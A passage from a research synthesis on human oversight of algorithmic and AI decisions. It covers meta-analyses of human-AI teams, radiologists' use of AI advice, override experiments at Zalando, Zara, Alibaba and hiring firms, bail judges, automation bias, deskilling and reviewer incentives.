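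Arithmetic may explain part of the split. A review is either fake or genuine, so whenever the person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 48% of the reviews, and the person would be right in 31% of those cases. To beat the AI, people would have to overrule it mainly in that 31%. With an AI that is right 97% of the time and a person who is right 80% of the time, the person would be right in 11% of disagreements.

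The type of task mattered too. When participants chose from a fixed set of options, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing or making images, they did better by 0.19, but with only 34 effect sizes the interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48. The evidence for a difference between the two types of task was stronger than the evidence for a gain in creation tasks. Setting a markdown is a decision task, while drafting a strategy is closer to creation.

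The 2024 review covers experiments only up to June 2023, so it provides little evidence about current AI. Its result was not consistent even within that period. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the supervision of AI systems, points out that the review found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023.

The same team has since repeated its review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find, screen and read the studies. By late October they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, hardly any of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). Without the outlying experiments, this shortfall was 0.20.

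Only 171 of those effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so evidence on this more demanding comparison is still fairly thin. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so most of the AI in it is older than what firms now use. The team checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, though a second AI agent from another developer checked the data extracted from 30 papers and found no wrong figures.

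Another synthesis, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel's *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), pooled 21 comparisons with about 2,800 participants and found that people with generative AI produced more creative ideas than people without it (effect size 0.27). This doesn't show that people with AI outperform AI alone, because they were compared only with unaided people.

These experiments may understate how useful people are at work, for two reasons. First, the person and the AI often have the same information. Someone judging a hotel review and the AI both have only the text, whereas a coat manager may have heard something about the zips that isn't in the AI's data. Second, the person and the AI usually both make the whole decision. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review gave them separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show a clear effect. In the 2026 data, the combination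 did better in experiments that divided the work, but the team treats this as a hypothesis to test, since those experiments may differ in other ways.

### How radiologists weigh an AI's advice

An average across experiments can't show whether people ignore good advice, follow bad advice or do both. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to find out. They had 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients, and randomly varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays but had no access to clinical histories, so radiologists who saw a history had information the AI lacked.

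Some of the radiologists judged each patient both with and without the AI. One group of 33 did so in sessions at least two weeks apart, to make it harder to remember earlier answers. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists. That is a weaker standard than the truth, but they got similar results when they constructed the standard in several other ways.

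The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy and slowed them by about 4%. Their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, so they hadn't ignored it. Clinical histories improved their accuracy by 4%, so they could make good use of information that the AI lacked. A statistical combination of the AI's predictions with the radiologists' own unaided estimates would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

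The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The advice improved radiologists' performance when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and worsened it when the prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was there.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source, where a weight of 1 means taking the evidence at full strength. The radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the AI's 0.26. Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is as likely as not, and the AI's prediction is strong enough to multiply the odds by ten. If the prediction were independent evidence, the radiologist should be 91% sure. With a weight of 0.26, the radiologist is only about 65% sure.

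Underweighting alone would make good advice less helpful, but not harmful. The harm came from correlation neglect, which here means treating the AI's prediction as independent of the radiologist's own reading of the same X-ray. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who has studied the X-ray puts the probability at 60%, while the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is above the base rate, a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will go above 60%. But the radiologist has already counted what the image shows, so the AI's lower estimate from the same image is a reason to go below 60%. The radiologists made this mistake when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, raising their estimates on average when a correct calculation would have lowered them.

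The AI reduced the radiologists' errors in some judgements and increased them in others, and these effects almost exactly cancelled out when weighted by how common they were. In about a quarter of judgements, the radiologists' way of reasoning should still have led them towards a better answer, and the AI cut their average error by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 22%, it should have led them in the wrong direction, and their error rose by 0.042. In the remaining half, they were likely to move the right way but could go too far, and their error rose by 0.032.

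Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should handle each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. For one common finding, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a miss costs enough, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If the radiologists had correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment, far more cases would have gone to a radiologist who could see the prediction.

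This is the clearest test of how experts use AI advice, because it measured the same radiologists on the same cases with and without the advice. But it tested a single academic image classifier that gave only probabilities, and the radiologists had just fifty practice cases to get used to it. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for generative AI, which can discuss its reasons and answer questions.

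Experience changes how people use AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year, though some still rejected half and others accepted almost all. They may have learned when the AI is right, or they may have developed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Patient mortality didn't change, which rules out a large effect in either direction but not a modest one.

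Firms could also choose AI that duplicates less of what their staff know. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring argues that a slightly weaker AI can make a better team if its information is independent of the person's. The markdown arithmetic supports this. If the software has an error variance of 1 and its errors correlate with the manager's at 0.5, adding the manager's judgment does not improve accuracy. If the software has a higher error variance of 1.2 but its errors are unrelated to the manager's, combining the two at the best weights lowers the variance to 0.92. A firm that intends to keep the manager may therefore make worse decisions if it buys whichever AI scores highest alone.

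### Why following the more confident party can fail

A fixed rule, such as following whichever party is more confident, cannot reliably correct bad weighting. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider yes-or-no questions on which a person and an AI each give a probability. Both are calibrated, meaning that of all the cases to which either gives 70%, exactly 70% turn out to be "yes". The paper proves that any rule for turning the two probabilities into an answer will do worse than the *less* accurate party in some situations, unless it in effect always follows the same party.

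A sensible rule can fail even when it relies on two well-calibrated judges. For example, a manager and a piece of software might each give a probability that a coat will sell out at full price.

| Number of coats | Manager's probability | Software's probability | Sells out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 90% | 90% | yes |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | no |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | no |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | yes |

The manager and the software are both calibrated. Of the 30 coats that the manager gives a 90% chance of selling out, 27 do, and of the 5 given a 40% chance, 2 do. The same is true of the software. Each alone is right about 30 of the 35 coats. Following the more confident one gives only 27 right answers, and so does averaging the two probabilities, because the more confident one is wrong every time they disagree. Answering "no" whenever they disagree would give 33, but nobody could know that without a record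 of how the coats sold when the two disagreed.

The theorem shows that no such rule can guarantee success without further knowledge of how the two sets of predictions relate, not that combinations usually fail. Peng and colleagues identify two kinds of knowledge that can help. If errors are independent, pooling works for the same reason that a majority vote works among independent jurors, but a firm can't assume that its staff and its software err independently. Otherwise, the firm can collect data on both parties' predictions and the results, and learn whom to follow in which cases.

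They also find one exception. It is always safe to follow a party that is both certain and calibrated. This supports an arrangement in which the AI decides and the manager steps in only for obvious mistakes, such as a full-price coat with a broken zip. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because the other party's disagreement is evidence too. In the table, the manager's 90% becomes 0% for the three coats where the software gives 40%.

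A manager who looks at the coat can do more than compare two probabilities. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) let the final decision depend on anything about the case, and derive conditions under which a person and an AI together beat either alone. The pair beats the AI if it corrects more errors in the AI's answers than it introduces, and beats the person if the same is true of the person's answers. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found what they call a "dominance trap", in which people working with a much stronger AI correct a smaller share of its errors. But the pair could still beat either alone when people were prone to automation bias, if their errors and the AI's were different enough.

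### Why the overseer may never find out

All of this assumes that somebody can learn how good the AI is. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, ask whether a person who supervises a machine will learn this from experience. In their model, a machine recommends whether to biopsy each patient in turn, and a doctor decides. Because the stakes are high, the doctor does what seems best for the current patient and doesn't experiment. The doctor finds out whether the machine was right only after a biopsy, so when the doctor overrules a recommendation to perform one, nobody learns which of them was correct.

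The doctor's experience is therefore a skewed sample, and more of it doesn't necessarily help. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that the doctor can hesitate forever, never ignoring the machine completely but regularly overruling it, even if it is better. The doctor can also come to believe that the machine is better when it isn't. A doctor with no dislike of machines could therefore overrule them often, so frequent overrides don't prove algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is the better guide.

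A retailer faces much the same problem. If a manager changes the software's 30% markdown on a coat to 40%, the chain sees how the coat sells at 40% but not how it would have sold at 30%. But a retailer can run an experiment that a hospital often can't. It can keep the software's price in a random share of the cases where the manager wants to override it, then compare profits with the cases where the manager's price was used.

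## What happened when firms let managers override algorithms?

Zalando, an online fashion retailer based in Germany, ran two experiments in which it blocked its managers' price overrides on some products and allowed them on others. The first covered about 32,000 products and the second about 650,000. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked for the company, report the results in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*.

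### Zalando's pricing experiments

Each week, Zalando's software forecasts how many of each product will sell in each country at 15 discount levels, from 0 to 70%. It then picks the discounts that should bring the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, who each oversee a product group such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace the software's discount with a deeper one. Pricing managers approve or reject these overrides in batches that can contain thousands of products, and check only whether the overall level of discount suits the country. The software's price stands unless a category manager overrides it, so the category managers are on the loop. Overrides made up about 7% of daily prices and brought in 15% of revenue, but only 7% of profit.

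To limit the risk to the business, Zalando first experimented only with overrides that it expected to be poor. It used its forecasts to compare the profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the software's price, and selected the half of overrides where the manager's price compared worst. These covered 124,923 articles, each a product in one of 12 countries. Zalando grouped similar articles into clusters so that customers wouldn't simply switch from a more expensive coat in one half of the experiment to a cheaper one in the other. It then blocked overrides in a random half of the clusters for 15 days, without the category managers' knowledge.

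Blocking the overrides raised prices by roughly a third. Revenue on those articles fell by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. Profit can rise while revenue falls if the discounted price barely covers costs. For example, if a coat costs 55 to buy and deliver, selling ten at 60 brings in 600 in revenue and 50 in profit. Selling only four at 80 cuts revenue to 320 but doubles profit to 100.

The 237% is so large partly because the base was small. Huelden and colleagues measure the change against the size of the profit or loss the articles would have made with overrides. When they split the sample in two by predicted quality, one part would have made a profit and the other a loss. Fifteen days is also too short to show what happened to the unsold coats. If Zalando later had to clear them at a deeper discount, the gain over the whole season would be smaller.

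The second experiment ran for 13 days and covered the whole assortment in eight countries, roughly five million articles. This time Zalando blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its predicted quality. The table shows the effect of blocking in both experiments, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Articles | Change in revenue | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: overrides predicted to be worse | −60% (−64 to −57) | +237% (+178 to +295) |
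| Second experiment: whole assortment | −4% (−8 to +1) | −4% (−9 to +2) |
| Second experiment: all articles with an override | −38% (−46 to −30) | −13% (−29 to +4) |
| Second experiment: overrides predicted to be better | −51% (−62 to −41) | −32% (−54 to −11) |
| Second experiment: overrides predicted to be worse | −21% (−28 to −14) | +11% (−9 to +30) |

Blocking all the overrides at Zalando had no clear effect on profit, which may have been because good and bad overrides offset each other. Blocking the half predicted to be better cut profit on those articles by about a third. The other half was probably losing money, although the estimate is also consistent with no effect.

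The worse half of the articles in the second experiment should resemble those in the first, yet the gain from blocking overrides was 11% instead of 237%. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the second figure isn't statistically significant because the sample was smaller, but sample size can't explain the gap, since even the top of the interval is only 30%. The overrides in the second experiment seem to have been milder, as blocking them raised prices by only about 15%, and the small base had inflated the first figure. These experiments therefore give a retailer much better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

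### One discount for every country

Category managers follow fashion closely and may notice that a style is losing popularity before it appears in the sales data. But they set the same discount for a product in every country, which keeps their workload manageable when the average category has about 39,000 products. The software sets a separate discount for each country, so discounts varied more between countries when Zalando blocked the overrides.

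Suppose a coat has gone out of fashion and needs a discount 10 points deeper in every country than the software proposes. The software proposes 10% in Sweden and 30% in Italy, so the right discounts are 20% and 40%. A manager who has spotted the trend sets 30% in both countries, which is right on average but 10 points too deep in Sweden and 10 points too shallow in Italy. The override is therefore as far off as the software's proposal in each country, even though the manager spotted a trend that the software's figures didn't reflect. If the manager could instead add 10 points to each country's figure, both discounts would be right. Zalando's experiments didn't test that kind of override, but trying it would take little effort.

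The experiments showed that a firm can predict the quality of overrides. In the first experiment, even within the bottom half of the ranking, the gain from blocking overrides was 58% smaller for the better-ranked articles than for the worse-ranked ones. The ranking uses forecasts that Zalando already had, so a retailer with similar software could block the least promising overrides and allow the rest.

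It is odd that this works, because if the software's own forecasts favour the manager's price, the software could have chosen that price itself. Huelden and colleagues believe it works because Zalando limits its software, for example by capping how much a price can change from one week to the next. These limits protect the company from bad forecasts, but they also rule out some large price cuts that would be profitable. Managers can exceed the limits, and a large cut that both the manager and the forecast favour is probably a good one. The researchers haven't tested this explanation directly. If it is right, managers help partly because they are allowed to exceed the limits, and Zalando might get some of the same benefit by loosening them.

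### Overrides when data are scarce

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that merchants at a retailer of replacement car parts reduced profitability by 5.77% on average when they could overrule a data-driven tool. Merchants raised profitability for products in their growth stage but lowered it for mature and declining ones.

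A likely reason is that a tool that learns from past sales has little data on a part whose sales have just begun to climb, but a long record for a mature part. Forecasting data from another large retailer fit this explanation. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers there improved on the model when historical data were limited or conditions were very uncertain. They made forecasts worse when stakeholders pressured them or their incentives differed from the company's.

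Managers don't necessarily save their overrides for such cases. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) studied store managers who received automatic recommendations on when and how much to reorder. They delayed orders that the system recommended, rushed to order when it recommended none, and tended to increase the quantity when they did follow a recommendation to order. They departed from the recommendations most when the algorithm was most precise, and complied more when demand was hard to forecast and their own judgement would have helped most. The paper's term for this is a "compliance trap". Managers seem to trust themselves on easy problems and the software on difficult ones, which is nearly the opposite of what the car-parts findings support.

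### Old habits at Zara

In 2008, the fashion chain Zara tried software that recommended clearance markdowns, and clearance revenue rose by 5.8% in the two pilot countries. Zara then rolled the software out more widely but let each country's manager make the final decision. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied how managers used it. During the winter 2010 sales, managers followed the recommendation 61% of the time in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46% where a franchise ran them. The median recommendation for a given week was no further price cut, while the median decision was a cut of 20%.

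Pay doesn't explain this, because managers earned more when revenue was higher. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute it to an older rule of thumb, under which managers cut the price if the stock would otherwise outlast the sale. This clears stock but doesn't always maximize revenue. For example, eight coats sold at €50 bring in €400, while ten sold at €35 bring in €350. Consistent with this explanation, managers departed from the software more often when a product had more weeks of stock left.

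Zara let managers override its software but changed the information it showed them. In 2011 it added a measure of revenue to their screens, with no clear effect. In 2012 it also showed each manager the same measure from the year before, and franchise managers then followed the software about 9.5 percentage points more often, compared with managers of Zara's own stores. The increase was largest, at about 15 points, among those who had followed it least. The revenue figure seems to have become useful only once managers could compare it with the previous year's.

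Zara's evidence about overrides is weaker than Zalando's because Zara changed the screens for everyone at once, and the pilot compared the software with the old process, not with the software plus a manager. IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) notes that managers who deviated more earned less revenue, but those managers may have differed in other ways.

### Changing the instruction instead of the worker

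In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm tells workers which box to use for each order and how to pack it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that this slowed packing. Some had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. Others couldn't or wouldn't follow a complicated instruction exactly, and often used a larger box.

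Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict when a worker was likely to switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised trial, this reduced the share of those packages for which workers switched boxes from 29.5% to 23.8%, and cut average packing time by 4.5%. A plan that is optimal on paper may be a poor one if workers can't follow it. Their overrides are then evidence of a fault in the plan that blocking them wouldn't fix.

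### Hiring against the test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for the same kind of routine service job, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. Half of the workers left within about 99 days, even though the firms had paid for several weeks of training. People hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 25% longer.

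Hoffman and colleagues count an exception whenever a manager hires someone while a higher-rated applicant goes unhired, with green the highest rating, then yellow, then red. The data cover 445 managers and 91,000 hires made with the test. On average, managers made about a fifth of the exceptions they could have made. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation above average, the people they hired stayed for about 6% less time, even compared with those hired by managers at the same location who had similar applicants.

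Nobody randomised who could make exceptions, so other explanations are possible. A manager may have hired a yellow applicant only because the green ones had turned the job down, and the data don't record offers. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at passed-over applicants who started work in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, though that estimate is imprecise. The gap was clearer when a manager had chosen a red applicant, with passed-over greens staying roughly 14% longer and passed-over yellows roughly 12% longer. At the firms that supplied data on hourly output, exceptions didn't bring in noticeably more productive workers either.

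The recruiters in this study generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues caution that managers' judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs.

### How far overseers differ

The clearest evidence on how overseers differ comes from a court. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large US city, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The law allows these judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scores this risk and recommends release or detention. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of its recommendations to detain high-risk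 ones.

Some judges override the algorithm simply because they want to release more or fewer people. To separate that preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 70% of defendants, and 18% of those commit misconduct. If the 70% whom the algorithm scored as safest would have had a misconduct rate of 15%, the judge's choices added three percentage points to the rate. Nobody observes what detained defendants would have done if released, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate it. They could do so because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so a stricter judge's detained defendants resemble people whom a more lenient judge released.

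On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

That 10% resembled the other judges in experience, demographics and politics, so a court couldn't have picked them out from their CVs, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid cases. After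 hearing that a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more of the low-risk defendants who came before them next.

Counting overrides is therefore a poor way to judge an overseer. At the hiring firms, the managers who overrode most did worst, but among the judges the override rate was almost unrelated to skill. An employer needs to know how each person's overrides turned out. If it finds the same spread as in this court, banning overrides would improve the average result but lose the contribution of its best people. However, pretrial release is unusual in having one legal objective, and a firm that wants profit, growth and loyal customers at once would find its managers harder to evaluate.

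### From advice to direct control

Some companies have responded by no longer having a person approve each decision. In 2016, an AI system from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and operators decided whether to apply them. By 2018, the system controlled the cooling directly, within safety limits, while operators stood by to take over. This arrangement suits cooling because sensors record most of what matters and an operator can usually reverse a poor setting before it does much damage. Google reported energy savings, but they don't show how much the operators' power to intervene contributed.

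In 2026, Business Insider obtained internal Amazon documents and messages about software that helps decide where warehouse employees work. One tool rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move to busier areas, according to Shopifreaks' summary of the reporting, *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). The documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. Amazon said those figures were inaccurate and came from hypothetical models.

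Some managers ignored the recommendations or found ways around them. Soon after one pilot began, a manager asked for someone to turn the system off and promised to explain later, according to newmoney's *Amazon*, a Greek account of the same reporting. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to suspend enforcement.

The managers complained in writing that the software pulled people away after brief dips in package volume, even though the work could return within minutes, and that it left some employees idle while different systems synchronised. One wrote that it ignored individual ability, and contrasted a very large man with a small 67-year-old woman at the job of chasing packages. El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* relays these complaints from Business Insider's report.

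Amazon's documents are less favorable to the managers. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary, describes overstaffing at some sites and managers who edited time records to hide hours. According to the documents, recommendations aren't enough without enforcement, which is the goal for 2026. Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of its article was wrong. The company said it was testing the tools at a small number of US sites, managers still made the final staffing decisions, and the problems were neither widespread nor persistent.

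Both sides may be right, since a manager can know that a lull won't last and also like having spare staff. None of the published material compares the results of following the software with those of overriding it, so it doesn't show which explanation applies more often.

One of the documents argues that Amazon can't meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy unless managers follow it. That is reasonable, but enforcing every recommendation would hide what the overrides would have achieved. Amazon could measure both by enforcing the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and allowing overrides on the rest. Managers who know about the enforcement may look for another way round it, which would reduce the gain. Zalando avoided this problem in its first experiment because its managers didn't know that the company was blocking their overrides.

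### What good overrides have in common

The overrides that helped mostly drew on relevant information that the system lacked or that its data did not yet reflect. For example, a growing product has a short sales history, and the risk score didn't include a defendant's ability to pay bail. But private information is not enough. The weaker judges had access to the same extra information as the better ones and used it badly.

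The results of overrides also depend on whether managers share the firm's goal. Zara's managers were trying to clear stock when the company wanted revenue, and they may have been quite good at it. An employer should check what its staff are trying to achieve before concluding that they suffer from algorithm aversion. If their goal differs from the firm's, a clearer on-screen display may do more good than a ban on overrides.

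Asking managers to give a reason for each override would help to separate these cases. A reason such as "The zip is faulty" adds a fact that the software lacks and that someone can check, while "We have too many left" relies on a number the software already has. A firm could allow overrides of the first kind and hold back the second kind unless the forecast supports them, then test the rule on a random sample.

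Nearly all of this evidence concerns narrow algorithms from before 2025, such as demand forecasts, test scores and packing rules. Their users could accept or replace an output but couldn't discuss it. A manager can now tell a generative AI model about the faulty zip and ask for a new price that takes it into account, which might keep the country-by-country detail that Zalando's managers lost. But the model might also change a correct answer to match a manager's mistake. It would also be harder to predict the quality of an override in much of the work that firms now give to AI. Zalando could rank overrides because it had a profit forecast for both prices, and few firms have anything comparable for two versions of a contract or a business plan.

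## Why do overseers miss errors, and can pay keep them attentive?

Most of the bail judges did harm by overruling an algorithm that was right. An overseer can also do harm by approving a wrong decision. In the formula for the value of a review, algorithm aversion raises f, the share of correct decisions the reviewer spoils, and automation bias lowers q, the share of errors the reviewer corrects.

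### Too little trust and too much

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked why people often choose a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical model. In their first study, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers. They used facts about past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how each had ranked among their classmates. A model built from the same kind of data also predicted these rankings.

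Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each one. Others saw the model's forecasts and the right answers, some saw both sets of forecasts, and the rest had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their pay for ten more applicants would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned them $1.

Participants who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded from this and four similar studies that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. A driver who loses 20 minutes by taking a shortcut of their own will probably think little of it, but may stop trusting a satnav that suggested the same one.

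However, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. They point out that the 2015 paper is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err, though others cite it as a measure of how often people use algorithms. That effect matters for overseers because their job is to look for errors.

Giving people some control over an algorithm seems to reduce their aversion to it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested how such control affects the results.

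The study's 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a maths test. Before each block of five students, participants chose to receive predictions from either a statistical model or another person. The two sets of predictions were almost identical, and participants knew that both were typically off by 15 to 20 percentiles. Only one of the two groups of participants could change the predictions they received.

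When participants couldn't change the predictions, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them make changes raised this share by 7 percentage points but also raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants changed 63% of the predictions, but their changes were smaller when the prediction came from the model than when it came from a person, which Sele and Chugunova interpret as automation bias.

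Participants were also slightly less likely to change badly wrong predictions. They changed 60% of those off by at least 26 percentiles and 64% of the rest, and they adjusted the worst predictions by less. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed as an "emergency brake".

That failure may have had little to do with attention. Participants saw the same short profile of each student that the model used. Nothing in the profile identifies a student who did far better than it suggests, so reading it more carefully wouldn't have revealed the error. The experiment is better evidence that reviewers need information the model lacks than that they are careless. The loss of accuracy was small, and a firm whose staff would otherwise ignore the model might gladly accept it.

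Wrong advice can also distort a reviewer's own judgement, and the reviewer is then no longer an independent check. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked participants to judge defendants with support from a supposed AI system, and found that incorrect support affected their judgements.

### Less practice, harder cases

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in automated factories and aircraft in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, leaving the operator to watch the machine and take over when it can't cope. The cases that reach the operator are therefore rare and unusually hard. The operator also has less practice than someone who does the job daily, and may not know what the machine has been doing in the last few minutes.

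Bainbridge added that even a motivated person can't stay attentive to a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. She also warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it by hand, and that their successors won't have those skills. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training. For the clothing chain, this would mean paying managers to practise setting prices that the software already sets well.

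The best recent measurements of skill loss come from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues. They compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors in Poland did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, since nobody assigned them at random.

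A Norwegian trial didn't find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
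| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI improved detection only for the inexperienced doctors. After adjustment for differences between patients, their results after the AI was removed were much the same as before it was introduced. The trial can't rule out a modest loss of skill. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. They had also gained up to two years of ordinary experience by then, which could have hidden some loss.

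The evidence on skill loss is mixed, and it comes from a mild test of Bainbridge's argument, because these doctors still handled the instrument and studied the screen themselves. A manager who stops setting prices altogether loses far more practice, and neither study covers that situation.

### Better AI, less effort

A reviewer who has kept their skills may still decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who can either follow an AI's advice or make the effort to find out for certain whether a candidate is good. Suppose a correct decision is worth 100 to the recruiter, and the effort of checking takes away 10. If the AI is right 80% of the time, checking gains 20 on average before subtracting the effort, so the recruiter checks and makes no mistakes. If a better AI is right 92% of the time, checking gains only 8, so the recruiter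 follows the advice and is right 92% of the time, down from 100% with the weaker AI.

The recruiter's choice is sensible given the recruiter's own stakes, but it is a problem for the firm if a bad hire harms the firm much more than the recruiter. In this model, algorithm aversion even improves decisions, because a recruiter who underrates the AI keeps checking.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged whether 44 job applicants were good enough at maths to interview. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so the right answers were known. Each recruiter had either no AI, an AI that was right 75% or 85% of the time, or one that was always right. Those with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was. The recruiters earned their normal hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. The figures in the table add each AI's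 estimated effect to the results without AI.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI clearly spent more time on each application than those with the 85% AI. It is doubtful that they also made better decisions, since the one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance. They did better on a score that also accounted for their confidence, but that difference was only borderline statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this difference would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the result on time and effort.

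Collins also points out that the 85% AI alone would have beaten the recruiters who used it. We can estimate how they lost those 11 points from the share of recommendations they followed. In 100 applications, they must have missed about 7 of the AI's 15 errors and reversed about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations. They were both inattentive and overconfident, and the overconfidence did more damage. These figures are rough, because the same calculation for the 75% AI implies that recruiters corrected nearly all its errors, which is hard to believe of people who were right only 72% of the time unaided.

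Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, also found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, yet gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. Telling reviewers either to trust the AI more or to trust it less would therefore correct one of these faults and worsen the other.

### Why paying for accuracy stops working

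The recruiters and the students in Zurich both earned more for accurate answers, but neither experiment varied the pay to test its effect. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argued in 2025 that such pay becomes less effective as AI improves, which they call the "human-AI contracting paradox". Yin, Su and Li explain and extend this reasoning in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

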